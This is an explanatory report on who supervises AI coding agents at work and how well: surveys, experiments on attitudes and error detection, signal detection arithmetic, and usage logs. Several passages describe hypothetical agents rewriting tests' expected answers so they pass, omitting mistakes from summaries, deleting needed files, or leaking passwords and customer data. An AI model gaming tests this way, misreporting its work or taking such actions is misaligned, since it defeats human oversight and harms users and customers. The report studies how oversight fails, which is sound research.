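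Sometimes neither employers nor their staff could choose whether to adopt AI features, because software suppliers added them to programs the employers already used, such as the sales software Salesforce.

The people who first tried a tool often differed from those who used it later. Companies mostly recruited "champions" or power users for their pilots, because enthusiasts would give plenty of feedback. Several companies later realised that what suited these people might not suit everyone else. A property company tested its tools on its most successful brokers, then found that less experienced brokers needed different things from AI and seemed to have more to gain. Pilots could also mislead a company about how well its staff will supervise a tool, because the champions who check its output during the pilot may not catch the same share of errors as the people who check it afterwards.

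Whether a default supervisor knows enough to do the job depends partly on why the company bought the tool. Some companies wanted to save experts from tedious work or from answering colleagues' questions, and in those cases the person reviewing the output usually knows the subject. A doctor, for example, can tell whether the notes of an appointment are accurate. At the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, Armstrong and Shah thought a novice couldn't safely use AI to assemble drug approval applications because she couldn't check what it wrote.

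In other cases the company wants AI to help beginners do work they haven't learned, which leaves the person with the least knowledge in charge of the output. One mechanical engineer used an AI coding tool to program the electronics in his prototypes after struggling to teach himself from online forums. He could see whether a prototype worked, but a new technician who asks AI how to repair a factory machine may not find out that the advice was wrong until the machine fails again.

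Training doesn't necessarily fill the gap. A Fortune 500 insurance company gave thousands of employees access to its internal AI platform with a ten-minute tutorial on using it securely. Overall, the MIT researchers found no consistent effect on the skills jobs required and no agreement on what training people needed.

Their evidence has limits as a guide to agents. The companies began to discuss agents only near the end of the research, so most of the new supervisors were reviewing drafts and answers rather than actions, such as deleting a file, that can take effect before anyone reviews them. The interviewees were often managers, who may see less of the tedium than the staff doing the reviewing. The study also describes a change in roles but doesn't measure how many people it affected. Armstrong and Shah expect agents to require more of their supervisors than older office automation did.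 Older programs followed fixed steps and passed anything unusual to a person, whereas an agent can choose among several ways of reaching a goal, and somebody has to judge whether it chose well.

A colleague can also become a supervisor by receiving AI-assisted work, like a programmer who has to approve somebody else's Copilot pull request. In the Founder Reports survey, 45% of workers had fixed or redone a coworker's work because they believed it relied too heavily on AI. The figure was 57% among managers and more senior staff, and 38% among employees who managed nobody. It was 73% at companies that required AI use, although if 6% of the sample worked at such companies, that result comes from only about 125 people. The survey covers only problems that someone noticed, so it can't show what share of errors get caught. It does suggest that errors the first supervisor misses often reach that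 person's manager.

### Who leaves, and who never starts

The mix of supervisors also changes when people leave. In October 2026 the staffing company SThree announced the results of a YouGov survey under the headline *Scientists and engineers leaving jobs that AI has changed "beyond recognition"*. The survey covered 4,126 employees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in the UK, the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Of these, 16% had seen colleagues leave in the past year after AI changed their work "beyond recognition". Some had seen colleagues leave over AI-related problems with career progression (14%) or unsustainable workloads (13%).

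The 16% is the share of respondents who said they had seen someone leave for this reason, and the share of technical staff who left could be much smaller. If everybody worked in a team of 20, and one person left for this reason in 16% of the teams, 16% of respondents could truthfully say they had seen it happen, although only 0.8% of staff had gone. The respondents were also describing other people's motives, which they may have guessed or heard second-hand. SThree makes its money from finding technical staff for employers, so it has an interest in the idea that they are hard to keep. It also reports that 45% said their organisation had struggled to replace specialists who left, but that figure covers departures for any reason.

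SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026), a blog post, retells a Guardian interview with a software engineer who quit corporate programming after a decade to join the police. He said that AI had taken much of the thinking and the fun out of coding, and that corporate work no longer felt secure. If he is typical of those who leave, companies are losing experienced people who could judge an agent's code but don't enjoy doing so, and the supervisors who remain will tend to like agents more than those who left.

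The opposite could also be happening. According to Founder Reports, the consulting firm McKinsey found that heavy users of AI were 7% more likely than light users to plan to leave their jobs within three to six months. People who plan to leave may not do so, and a heavy user who does move to another company will probably keep supervising agents there. Her old employer would lose a volunteer and might give her agents to a colleague who didn't ask to supervise them.

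Some people stay in their jobs but never supervise an agent. Founder Reports also cites a Gallup survey of employees who had AI tools available and didn't use them, in which 46% said they preferred to keep working as they did. About four in ten gave reasons such as ethical opposition, worries about privacy or doubt that AI could help them. So where AI use is optional, some of the people most inclined to doubt an agent don't supervise one. If it were mandatory, they would, but perhaps too reluctantly to do it well.

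### Seniority, occupation and attitudes

Supervisors are more common in some occupations than in others. In August 2026, 44% of employees in the technology industry used AI every day, according to Gallup, compared with 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. In the other seven industries, the share was between 8% and 17%. In the Founder Reports survey, whose respondents all use AI a lot, software engineers were the most frequent users, with 71% using it daily, followed by marketing staff at 63%.

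Senior people use AI more than their staff. Founder Reports cites Gallup figures showing that, in organisations that make AI tools available, 67% of leaders used them daily or weekly, compared with 46% of employees without management duties. Kemp reports that among those who used AI, leaders were also more likely to call its effect on their productivity extremely positive (21%, compared with 13% of individual contributors). He thinks this is partly because leaders do more of the work that AI suits, such as analysis and planning. A director who has found AI useful for summarising reports may expect too much of an agent that edits a program, and she may also decide how closely her staff should check it.

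In technical work, agents may be pushing supervision towards senior staff. Almost a third of the technical employees in the SThree survey said senior colleagues were doing work that juniors used to do. Armstrong and Shah associate AI tools with slower hiring of junior programmers, although they can't tell whether companies are responding to what the tools do now or to what they expect the tools to do later. Experienced programmers are presumably better than beginners at spotting bad changes, but they also have other work to do.

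The largest survey to single out people who run agents comes from Microsoft, which sells agents. For its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), a research firm surveyed 20,000 knowledge workers in ten countries, all of whom used AI at work. Microsoft classed 16% of them as "Frontier Professionals", who use agents for multi-step tasks and build multi-agent systems. They sound like careful supervisors. In this group, 43% said they deliberately did some work without AI to keep their skills sharp, compared with 30% of other users. Before starting work, 53% said they paused to decide what AI should do and what a person should do, compared with 33% of other users.

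This evidence has limits. Microsoft's definition of the group also includes routinely rethinking how work is done and helping to set shared standards for AI, so thoughtful people were more likely to qualify. Their managers were also more likely to set quality standards for AI work (83% against 57%), which may explain part of the difference. Most importantly, the survey recorded what people said about their habits, and someone who sincerely believes she pauses to think can still approve a dangerous command.

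People who use AI often don't always trust it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* compares a recent survey in 17 countries with one from late 2022. Between the two, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while trust in AI tended to fall. In the Founder Reports survey, 80% of daily AI users said they reviewed a coworker's work more carefully if they knew AI had helped, compared with 77% of all workers. The survey didn't cover work done by their own agents, which they may be less suspicious of.

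Segal and Rachitsky (2026) report in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* that about half of the tech workers who answered their newsletter's survey felt more capable and confident because of AI, while the other half felt less sure of their value. Both groups may include people who supervise agents every day. A developer who fears that an agent will replace her might look harder for its mistakes, or she might keep quiet about them to avoid seeming resistant to AI.

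Nobody appears to have counted the people who supervise agents, or how many of them volunteered. Gallup asks about any use of AI, so its figures group someone who asks a chatbot to reword an email with someone running five agents. Microsoft, which counts both people and agents, found that the number of agents active in its office software had grown fifteenfold in a year, but it doesn't say how many people were responsible for them or how many sessions each person supervised. There are also no reliable figures for how many supervisors have left because of AI. Employers could find out some of this from their own records, since an agent's logs normally show whose account started a session and GitHub records who approved a pull request. They would have to ask supervisors whether they had wanted the job, and supervisors might hesitate to tell an employer that counts AI use in their appraisals.

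## Do people who like AI miss more of its errors?

People who volunteer to supervise AI agents mostly like AI. If liking AI makes people worse at spotting its mistakes, a company that relies on volunteers to supervise its agents will miss more of those mistakes. In the largest experiment on this question, people with a low opinion of AI caught more of its errors than people with a high opinion did. They also rejected more of its correct answers, which matters a great deal when errors are rare.

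### Checking an AI's reading of a table

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people in the United States each checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a claim, such as that a company's emissions of a certain type in 2020 were 533 tonnes "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the claims by hand to control which ones were wrong. They modelled the errors on ones language models had made in earlier work, and experts had already established the right figures.

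The researchers varied three things, which gave them eight groups:

- Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a claim. The others only had to reject it.
- The first three claims were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their pay of £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of them came with a wrong claim and three with a correct one.

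The researchers measured attitudes in a separate survey, in which 3,187 people answered six questions about AI and automation. A week later they invited all the respondents to the table task, presenting it as unrelated so that the survey would be less likely to influence the results. Only 1,230 took part, and people who hadn't taken the survey filled the remaining places.

The researchers split the 1,230 people who took the survey into quarters by their attitude scores. People in the two quarters with less favourable views of AI caught more of the wrong claims and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the correct claims. The link between attitude and accuracy remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Attitude also predicted performance better than any demographic factor. People who hadn't taken the survey performed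 much like those in the two quarters with more favourable views, so a company that recruits reviewers without asking about their attitudes may get people who miss more errors.

The experimental changes made less difference. Three wrong claims at the start didn't make people noticeably more suspicious of the rest, and the bonus had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small or because people were already doing their best. Having to type in the right value made people reject fewer claims, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to reject, but this difference disappeared in the regression analysis.

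The extra effort may have discouraged people from objecting. Some may also have looked for the right value and found that the claim was correct. An agent's supervisor often faces similar extra work, because if she refuses an action she may have to work out what the agent should do instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias, in a sentence that mentions the missed errors but not the drop in false alarms.

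Nobody can randomly assign attitudes, so the experiment can't show that disliking AI causes people to catch more errors; people who dislike AI might just be more careful readers. The attitude results also come only from the 39% of survey respondents who came back, and all the participants were crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. The AI wasn't helping them finish a project of their own, and they couldn't interrupt it halfway or ask it to run a test, as a developer can with an agent. The claims were wrong in four of the seven tables that counted, probably a far higher error rate than that of an agent's individual actions.

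### Confidence in AI at work

A survey of office work suggests one way a good opinion of AI could lead people to miss its errors. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used generative AI at work every week for examples of how they had used it. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the 936 examples they gave, for instance by checking facts against another source or testing code.

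The more confident people were that the AI could do a task, the less likely they were to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about half the odds. A worker with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking at one level of confidence would have about a 43% chance at the next level up and a 27% chance at the one above that. But the odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence people had in their own ability, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

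General trust in generative AI made no difference once the analysis included confidence about the specific task. This may not conflict with the emissions experiment, which didn't measure confidence about the task, but it suggests that "likes AI" is a crude description of a supervisor. A developer may trust an agent to fix a test but not to change a customer database.

Lee and colleagues relied on people's reports of their own thinking and didn't check whether anyone had missed an error. Some of the confidence in AI may have been justified, since a worker who has seen a chatbot tidy up a hundred emails has little reason to study the next one closely. Other people had reasons unrelated to confidence for not checking closely. A sales representative said he had a daily quota to meet and no time to ponder the results, and 58 of the 319 participants described obstacles to inspecting the AI's answers,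 such as not knowing enough about the subject.

### Later experiments, and one that disagrees

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did measure missed errors. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions that have a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting one to others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. Those who had it got 71% right when it was set to be accurate and 32% when it was set to be wrong. When people consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer, they followed that answer about 80% of the time.

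An increase of one standard deviation in trust in AI went with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer from the chatbot and about 1.6 times the odds of consulting it at all. If the same is true of agents, the people who run the most sessions will tend to catch the smallest share of errors, so the share caught across all of a company's sessions will be lower than the average employee's catch rate.

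However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the questions, when relying on the chatbot could already have raised it. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found that participants randomly assigned to receive AI advice on planning an event became more confident in AI. The emissions experiment avoids this problem because its survey came a week before the task.

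An earlier study by Colombatto and colleagues points the other way. In it, 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could ask for an AI's plan, from which the researchers had removed an important step. People who were more confident in the AI were more likely to ask for its plan and copied it more closely, but they were no less likely to include the missing step. Only 15% of the plans written with the AI's help included it, compared with 30% of those written without. The researchers acknowledge that so few people included the step that the study may have been unable to detect a difference between confident and doubtful users. Being suspicious of the AI may also help people less in noticing a missing step than in noticing a wrong number.

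Paying people to be accurate has had limited success in these newer studies too. Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined payment for correct answers with immediate feedback, which reduced people's dependence on the chatbot but didn't eliminate it. The 2026 paper *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports that wrong advice had this effect even when people had an incentive to be accurate. The AI in that study was almost always wrong, so people might behave differently with one that is usually right.

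### Two equally skilled reviewers

A sceptic who catches more errors may be better at recognising them, or she may just object more often. Psychologists can separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who oversee AI.

Suppose each of an agent's actions has a score for how suspicious it looks to a reviewer. Good actions score 0 on average, and bad ones score higher. The scores for each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some good actions look more suspicious than some bad ones. The distance between the two averages, called d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the reviewer can tell good actions from bad. If d′ is 0, she can't tell them apart.

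She also has a threshold, and rejects any action that scores above it. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then:

**catch rate = 1 − Φ(threshold − d′)**

**false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(threshold)**

Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 1, but one is lenient, with a threshold of 1.5, and the other is strict, with a threshold of 0.5. Each reviews 1,000 actions, of which 10 are bad. The table adds a third reviewer who is as lenient as the first but more skilled.

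| Reviewer | d′ | Threshold | Bad actions caught, out of 10 | Good actions rejected, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1 | 1.5 | about 3 | 66 |
| Strict | 1 | 0.5 | about 7 | 305 |
| Lenient and more skilled | 2 | 1.5 | about 7 | 66 |

The strict reviewer catches about four more bad actions than the lenient one but raises 239 more false alarms, or roughly 62 for each extra catch. If a false alarm takes two minutes to check, the extra ones take about a working day. That is time well spent if a typical bad action would wipe a customer database, but not if the bad actions are mostly untidy file names. The skilled reviewer catches as many bad actions as the strict one without the additional false alarms.

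Which of the two equally skilled reviewers is more accurate depends on what share of the actions are bad. In this example, the lenient reviewer makes the right decision 93% of the time and the strict one 69%. If four in every seven actions were bad, as in the scored part of the emissions experiment, the lenient reviewer would be right only 58% of the time, while the strict one would still be right 69% of the time. The sceptics in that experiment may have been more accurate only because they objected more, in a test where objecting was usually right. With an agent that seldom errs, the same habit could make them less accurate than the enthusiasts, even if they caught more errors. Beck and colleagues didn't calculate d′ for each attitude group, so it is unclear whether the sceptics were also more skilled.

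The best threshold also depends on the reviewer's accuracy relative to the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models someone who decides whether to take an AI's advice or keep her own answer. A tendency to accept the advice improves her results if the AI is more accurate than she is, but can harm them if it is less accurate. An enthusiast's leniency may therefore be sensible for routine work that an agent does better than she does, but dangerous in the part of the program that she understands better than the agent.

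### Scepticism and competence in practice

Real reviewers may be less skilled than the ones in the example. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. By the formulas, those rates give a d′ of about 0.6 and a threshold of about 1.45, so as a group these people were about as lenient as the example's lenient reviewer and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The estimate is rough because it pools many people and covers only the questions they chose to ask the chatbot about.

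In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people's trust in AI was also only weakly related to their scores on a short intelligence test. All the correlations between the personal traits they measured were between −0.19 and 0.18. People who rarely or never consulted the chatbot trusted AI much less than regular users did, but their scores on the test were nearly the same.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured skill and threshold directly. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, while others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's recommendations made people accept a theme on weaker evidence but didn't significantly change their skill (d′). People who knew more about this kind of puzzle had a higher d′, but their thresholds were no different from other people's, and their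 knowledge didn't protect them from the shift caused by the recommendations. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so professional programmers might respond differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that an expert will also be suspicious enough.

Assuming that doubtful supervisors will catch errors is just as risky, because they still have to find out whether their doubts are justified. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on AI advice and distinguishes between scepticism, verification and reliance. Someone may suspect an answer and use it anyway, or check it and fail to find the mistake. Few of the reviewed studies measured scepticism directly. Most recorded only whether people relied on the AI, so they can't show whether those who followed a bad answer never doubted it or doubted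 it but were unable to check.

The results for the emissions tables show that doubt helps only up to a point. Participants caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those in which the claim gave a value from the wrong year or category. Anyone could find these by checking the table. Participants caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for which figures count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The claim about one table, from the company BlackBerry, was correct, but recognising this required knowledge of two different ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted the claim, and more scepticism would have led even more of them to reject it.

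Scepticism might be enough to make the developer at the online shop open the three tests and see that the agent had changed the expected answers. But she would need more than scepticism to know whether a new delivery charge for the Scottish islands was right. If the company replaced her with a colleague who distrusts AI but has never seen the pricing code, it would probably get more rejections, and perhaps fewer well-founded ones. It couldn't count on enthusiasts to have the necessary knowledge either. Tully and her co-authors found that people who know less about AI tend to be keener to use it.

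People can learn when to be sceptical if they find out how often the AI is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of science and logic questions with an AI that argued for either the right or the wrong answers. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an AI with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI with a record of being wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one with a record of being right 38%. People who enjoy thinking hard were the best at resisting persuasion, but resisting is a mistake when the AI is right.

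This may be why three wrong claims at the start of the emissions task had so little effect, since participants apparently had to spot the errors themselves. An agent's supervisor finds out quickly when a test fails. But if she approves deleting a file that another team needs next month, she may never hear about it, and her opinion of the agent won't drop.

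## How do experienced users supervise agents in practice?

Usage logs show that heavy users give an agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often. These logs cover people who have spent months with an agent, while most experiments on attitudes to AI give people a table or a puzzle for a few minutes.

### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

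The most experienced people in these figures used the agent heavily. The comparison covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day.

Part of the rise in auto-approve could be a selection effect. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the agent but only 30 of the 80 do, the share who auto-approve doubles to 40% without anyone changing their habits. Anthropic acknowledges that default settings may also have contributed. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default, so some people may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automatic action check the default on most plans, so the February figures come from an older version of the product.

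### Better-aimed supervision, or less of it?

Anthropic believes that experienced users supervise agents differently, not necessarily less. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have a better sense of when to step in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical reading of the same figures, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but even experienced users let about 91 of every 100 turns run without interruption.

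The extra interruptions may mostly replace the refusals that auto-approve removes. Anthropic treats approving actions and interrupting as separate ways to supervise, so a refused prompt presumably doesn't count as an interruption. If all users refuse 3% of the prompts they see, which is the average Anthropic reported later, a user who sees three prompts in a turn has about a 9% chance of refusing at least one. If new users see prompts in 80% of sessions and experienced users in 60%, refusals and interruptions together would stop the agent in about 12% of new users' turns and 14% of experienced users' turns. With ten prompts per turn, the figures would be 26% and 25%. Whether experienced users intervene more often overall therefore depends on how many prompts a turn contains, which Anthropic doesn't report.

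A refusal also prevents the action, while an interruption may come too late. If the agent at the online shop deletes a table of past orders, the developer won't get them back by interrupting it a second later.

The reasons users interrupt agents don't show how often they prevent harm. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing harm isn't among the common reasons listed, but some of the corrections may have prevented it, and the list leaves out nearly a third of interruptions. Harmful actions are probably also too rare to make such a list even if users stopped every one. In Anthropic's sample of business traffic,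 only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because the agent was making fewer mistakes. A falling intervention rate can therefore be a good sign, and a rising one can simply mean that people are attempting harder work. Anthropic mentions harder work as a possible reason for the increase among its customers.

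Interruptions are also a small part of supervision. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in another 45.7% they waited for it to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. A developer who starts interrupting twice as often but stops reading the finished code could therefore be supervising less overall.

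Developers may check an agent's work less closely when it writes nearly all the code. In 41% of sessions in the same logs, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer committed (saved to the project's official history). Developers kept 65% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's work may have been closer to what users wanted, or the users may have been less critical. An automatic scan found about 3.8 times as many new security flaws per line in these sessions as in code that people wrote themselves. This is evidence against the agent's work being better, but it doesn't prove that users were careless. An equally careful reviewer would miss more flaws in code that contained more of them, and the projects may also have differed.

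Researchers would need to know which turns were harmful to tell whether experienced users interrupt the right ones. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 turns were harmful. Someone who interrupted 9% of turns at random would stop about one of the ten, so experienced users who stopped six would be choosing well. The researchers would also have to check that each interruption came before the damage, compare users on similar tasks, and count refused prompts and mistakes that users caught afterwards. Following the same people from their first session would remove the effect of users dropping out.

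Anthropic has some of the data needed to compare harm in sessions run by more and less experienced users. In 2026 it had a model grade sessions for how much harm they contained and whether the user had asked for that harm. It hasn't published the grades broken down by user experience, and it graded only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, so the comparison would leave out any harm those systems missed.

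Another way to study supervision is to plant errors and see whether users catch them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes it had a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily noticed the defects that made the checks fail but often overlooked the others while remaining highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

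Experienced users may not step in when something goes wrong, because they first need a sign that it has. A supervisor can also be busy without being effective. In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, a regular AI user described checking a system's work at first, then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent ran.

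### People who know the task better

Someone who has run an agent 750 times can still know little about the task she gives it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines users' knowledge of the task, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

Claude read each session and rated the user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely she gave directions, what she asked the agent to verify, and whether she corrected the agent more often than it corrected her. The rating applies only to the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking her first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and spots the case it gets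 wrong.

The study also divided the decisions in each session into planning (what to do and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. They also seem to judge plans more critically, since Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of permission prompts. But executing a sound plan can still cause harm. For example, "free up disk space" is a reasonable plan, but the agent could delete files the user needs.

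Experts also have more to check. An instruction from a novice typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. A typical session has about four instructions, so an expert who gave four would have nearly 13,000 words to check.

Anthropic measured success by having Claude judge whether the user had achieved what she set out to do. To count as a "verified success", a session also needed at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, committed code that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. The study compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, from users in similar occupations.

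| Outcome | Novices | Users rated intermediate or above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned without writing code, among sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a supervisor apparently needs a working knowledge of the subject more than mastery. However, the study doesn't measure success and expertise independently. Claude rated both from the same transcript, and a user whose session was going well may have sounded more expert. Two of the three signals of expertise, asking for checks and correcting the agent, are also part of supervising it, so to some extent the study classed people as experts because they supervised well.

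Whether a session succeeds also doesn't show whether the user caught harm. Suppose the agent at the online shop got the three tests to pass by changing their expected answers. The session could count as a verified success if the developer thanked the agent and committed the code, but as a failure if she noticed the change and stopped the agent for the day. An agent could also repair the program perfectly but expose customers' addresses in the process.

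Experts reached verified success in 15% of the sessions where they hit trouble, compared with 4% for novices. But the study counted a session as troubled only if there was evidence of trouble, such as an error message, a failed test or a frustrated user. These results therefore show only how people respond to visible problems, which participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also handled well.

People in software jobs did only slightly better than everyone else. Of their sessions that changed code, 34% were verified successes, compared with 29% for other occupations. A lawyer who has an agent write a script to find missing clauses can test it on contracts she knows. She may be much less able to tell whether the script sends copies of those contracts to an outside server, and if she missed that, the success rate wouldn't show it.

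### What developers do before, during and after a run

Logs don't show everything a supervisor does, such as reading code in another window. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked their 17 developers to describe the whole process, in interviews in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. They described four forms of oversight:

- A priori control: setting limits and giving standing instructions before assigning a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another used the default mode and had hardly looked at the settings.
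- Co-planning: drafting a plan with the agent and splitting the job into small pieces that are easy to test. When an agent kept missing the point, one developer wrote the crucial lines of code himself and let it do the rest.
- Real-time monitoring: following the agent's work and stepping in. The developers rarely did this, and most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.
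- Post hoc review: checking and correcting the finished work. Developers discussed this more than any other form. It took longer than reviewing their own code because they hadn't written it, and each time the agent fixed something they felt they had to read everything again.

Experienced users reviewed an agent's work more carefully when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations.

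The researchers suspect that monitoring was rare because the developers they studied gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Watching may have become more common, or developers may use the word loosely. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). This fits the usage logs, where the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction.

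In the same survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Their most common worry, shared by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that pass review. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, while only two wanted it to check in solely when something risky or unexpected happened.

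### Four shortcuts

Nobody can read everything an agent produces and still save much time. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers had adopted four shortcuts for reviewing finished work. The researchers see these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but each depends on an assumption that can fail.

Some developers checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. One said he didn't care what the agent did in between. This saves a lot of reading, and a bad plan is worth catching early, but these developers would not notice if the agent departed from a good plan.

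Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. That might work if the tests covered everything that mattered, including what the program must not do. But an agent may write the tests as well as the code, as one developer's agent did, and can misunderstand the task the same way in both. Tests also can't detect an action that left the program unchanged, such as copying a password to a public website.

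The third shortcut was to skim. Developers glanced over the agent's summary, the names of new functions or a diagram the agent had drawn of its own code. Skimming can reveal an unnecessary function or a missing file. It is much less likely to reveal a wrong number in a line that looks like all the others, and the agent can leave its mistakes out of the summary.

Finally, developers tended to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident if they agreed, which is reasonable only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is probably the most worrying shortcut for a safety case, because developers check least where they are least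 able to notice a problem.

The study doesn't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, because the researchers asked people how they worked but didn't test how well they reviewed.

### A quick check that relies on expertise

A shortcut can work well if its user knows what to look for. At the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, scientists were testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to classify when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo, the lead researcher, first looked at a simple graph of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite directions. If they don't, something has gone wrong, and he can see it in seconds without reading any code.

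Even this check would miss some errors. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers it 1. An agent that passes data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The program would still run without an error message and the two lines would still alternate, so Ryo would have to think of this possibility and check for it specifically.

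The team ran each task and then studied the results, logs and failures, rather than watching the agents continuously. That was how they found that an agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. They had unusually good reason to look closely, because finding the agents' mistakes was their job. Someone who needed the fly data to meet a paper deadline might have accepted the number, since it was close to the right answer.

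They also disagreed about how much to tell the agent at the start. A detailed prompt could prevent mistakes, but the project's supervisor worried that it could "smuggle a solution" into the test, and other scientists wouldn't write such detailed prompts. Ordinary users face a similar choice. The developer at the online shop can spell out every rule for delivery charges, which takes time and requires her to know them all, or let the agent guess some and try to spot the wrong guesses later.

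### Passing supervision to other agents

Some experienced users now have agents supervise other agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects and asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised agents. The researchers compared these diagrams with engineer Thomas Sheridan's five-stage account of how people supervise automatic systems such as aircraft autopilots. They had to add stages, including "Wait". While the agent worked, developers planned another task, supervised a different agent or watched YouTube. Some alternated between waiting and monitoring.

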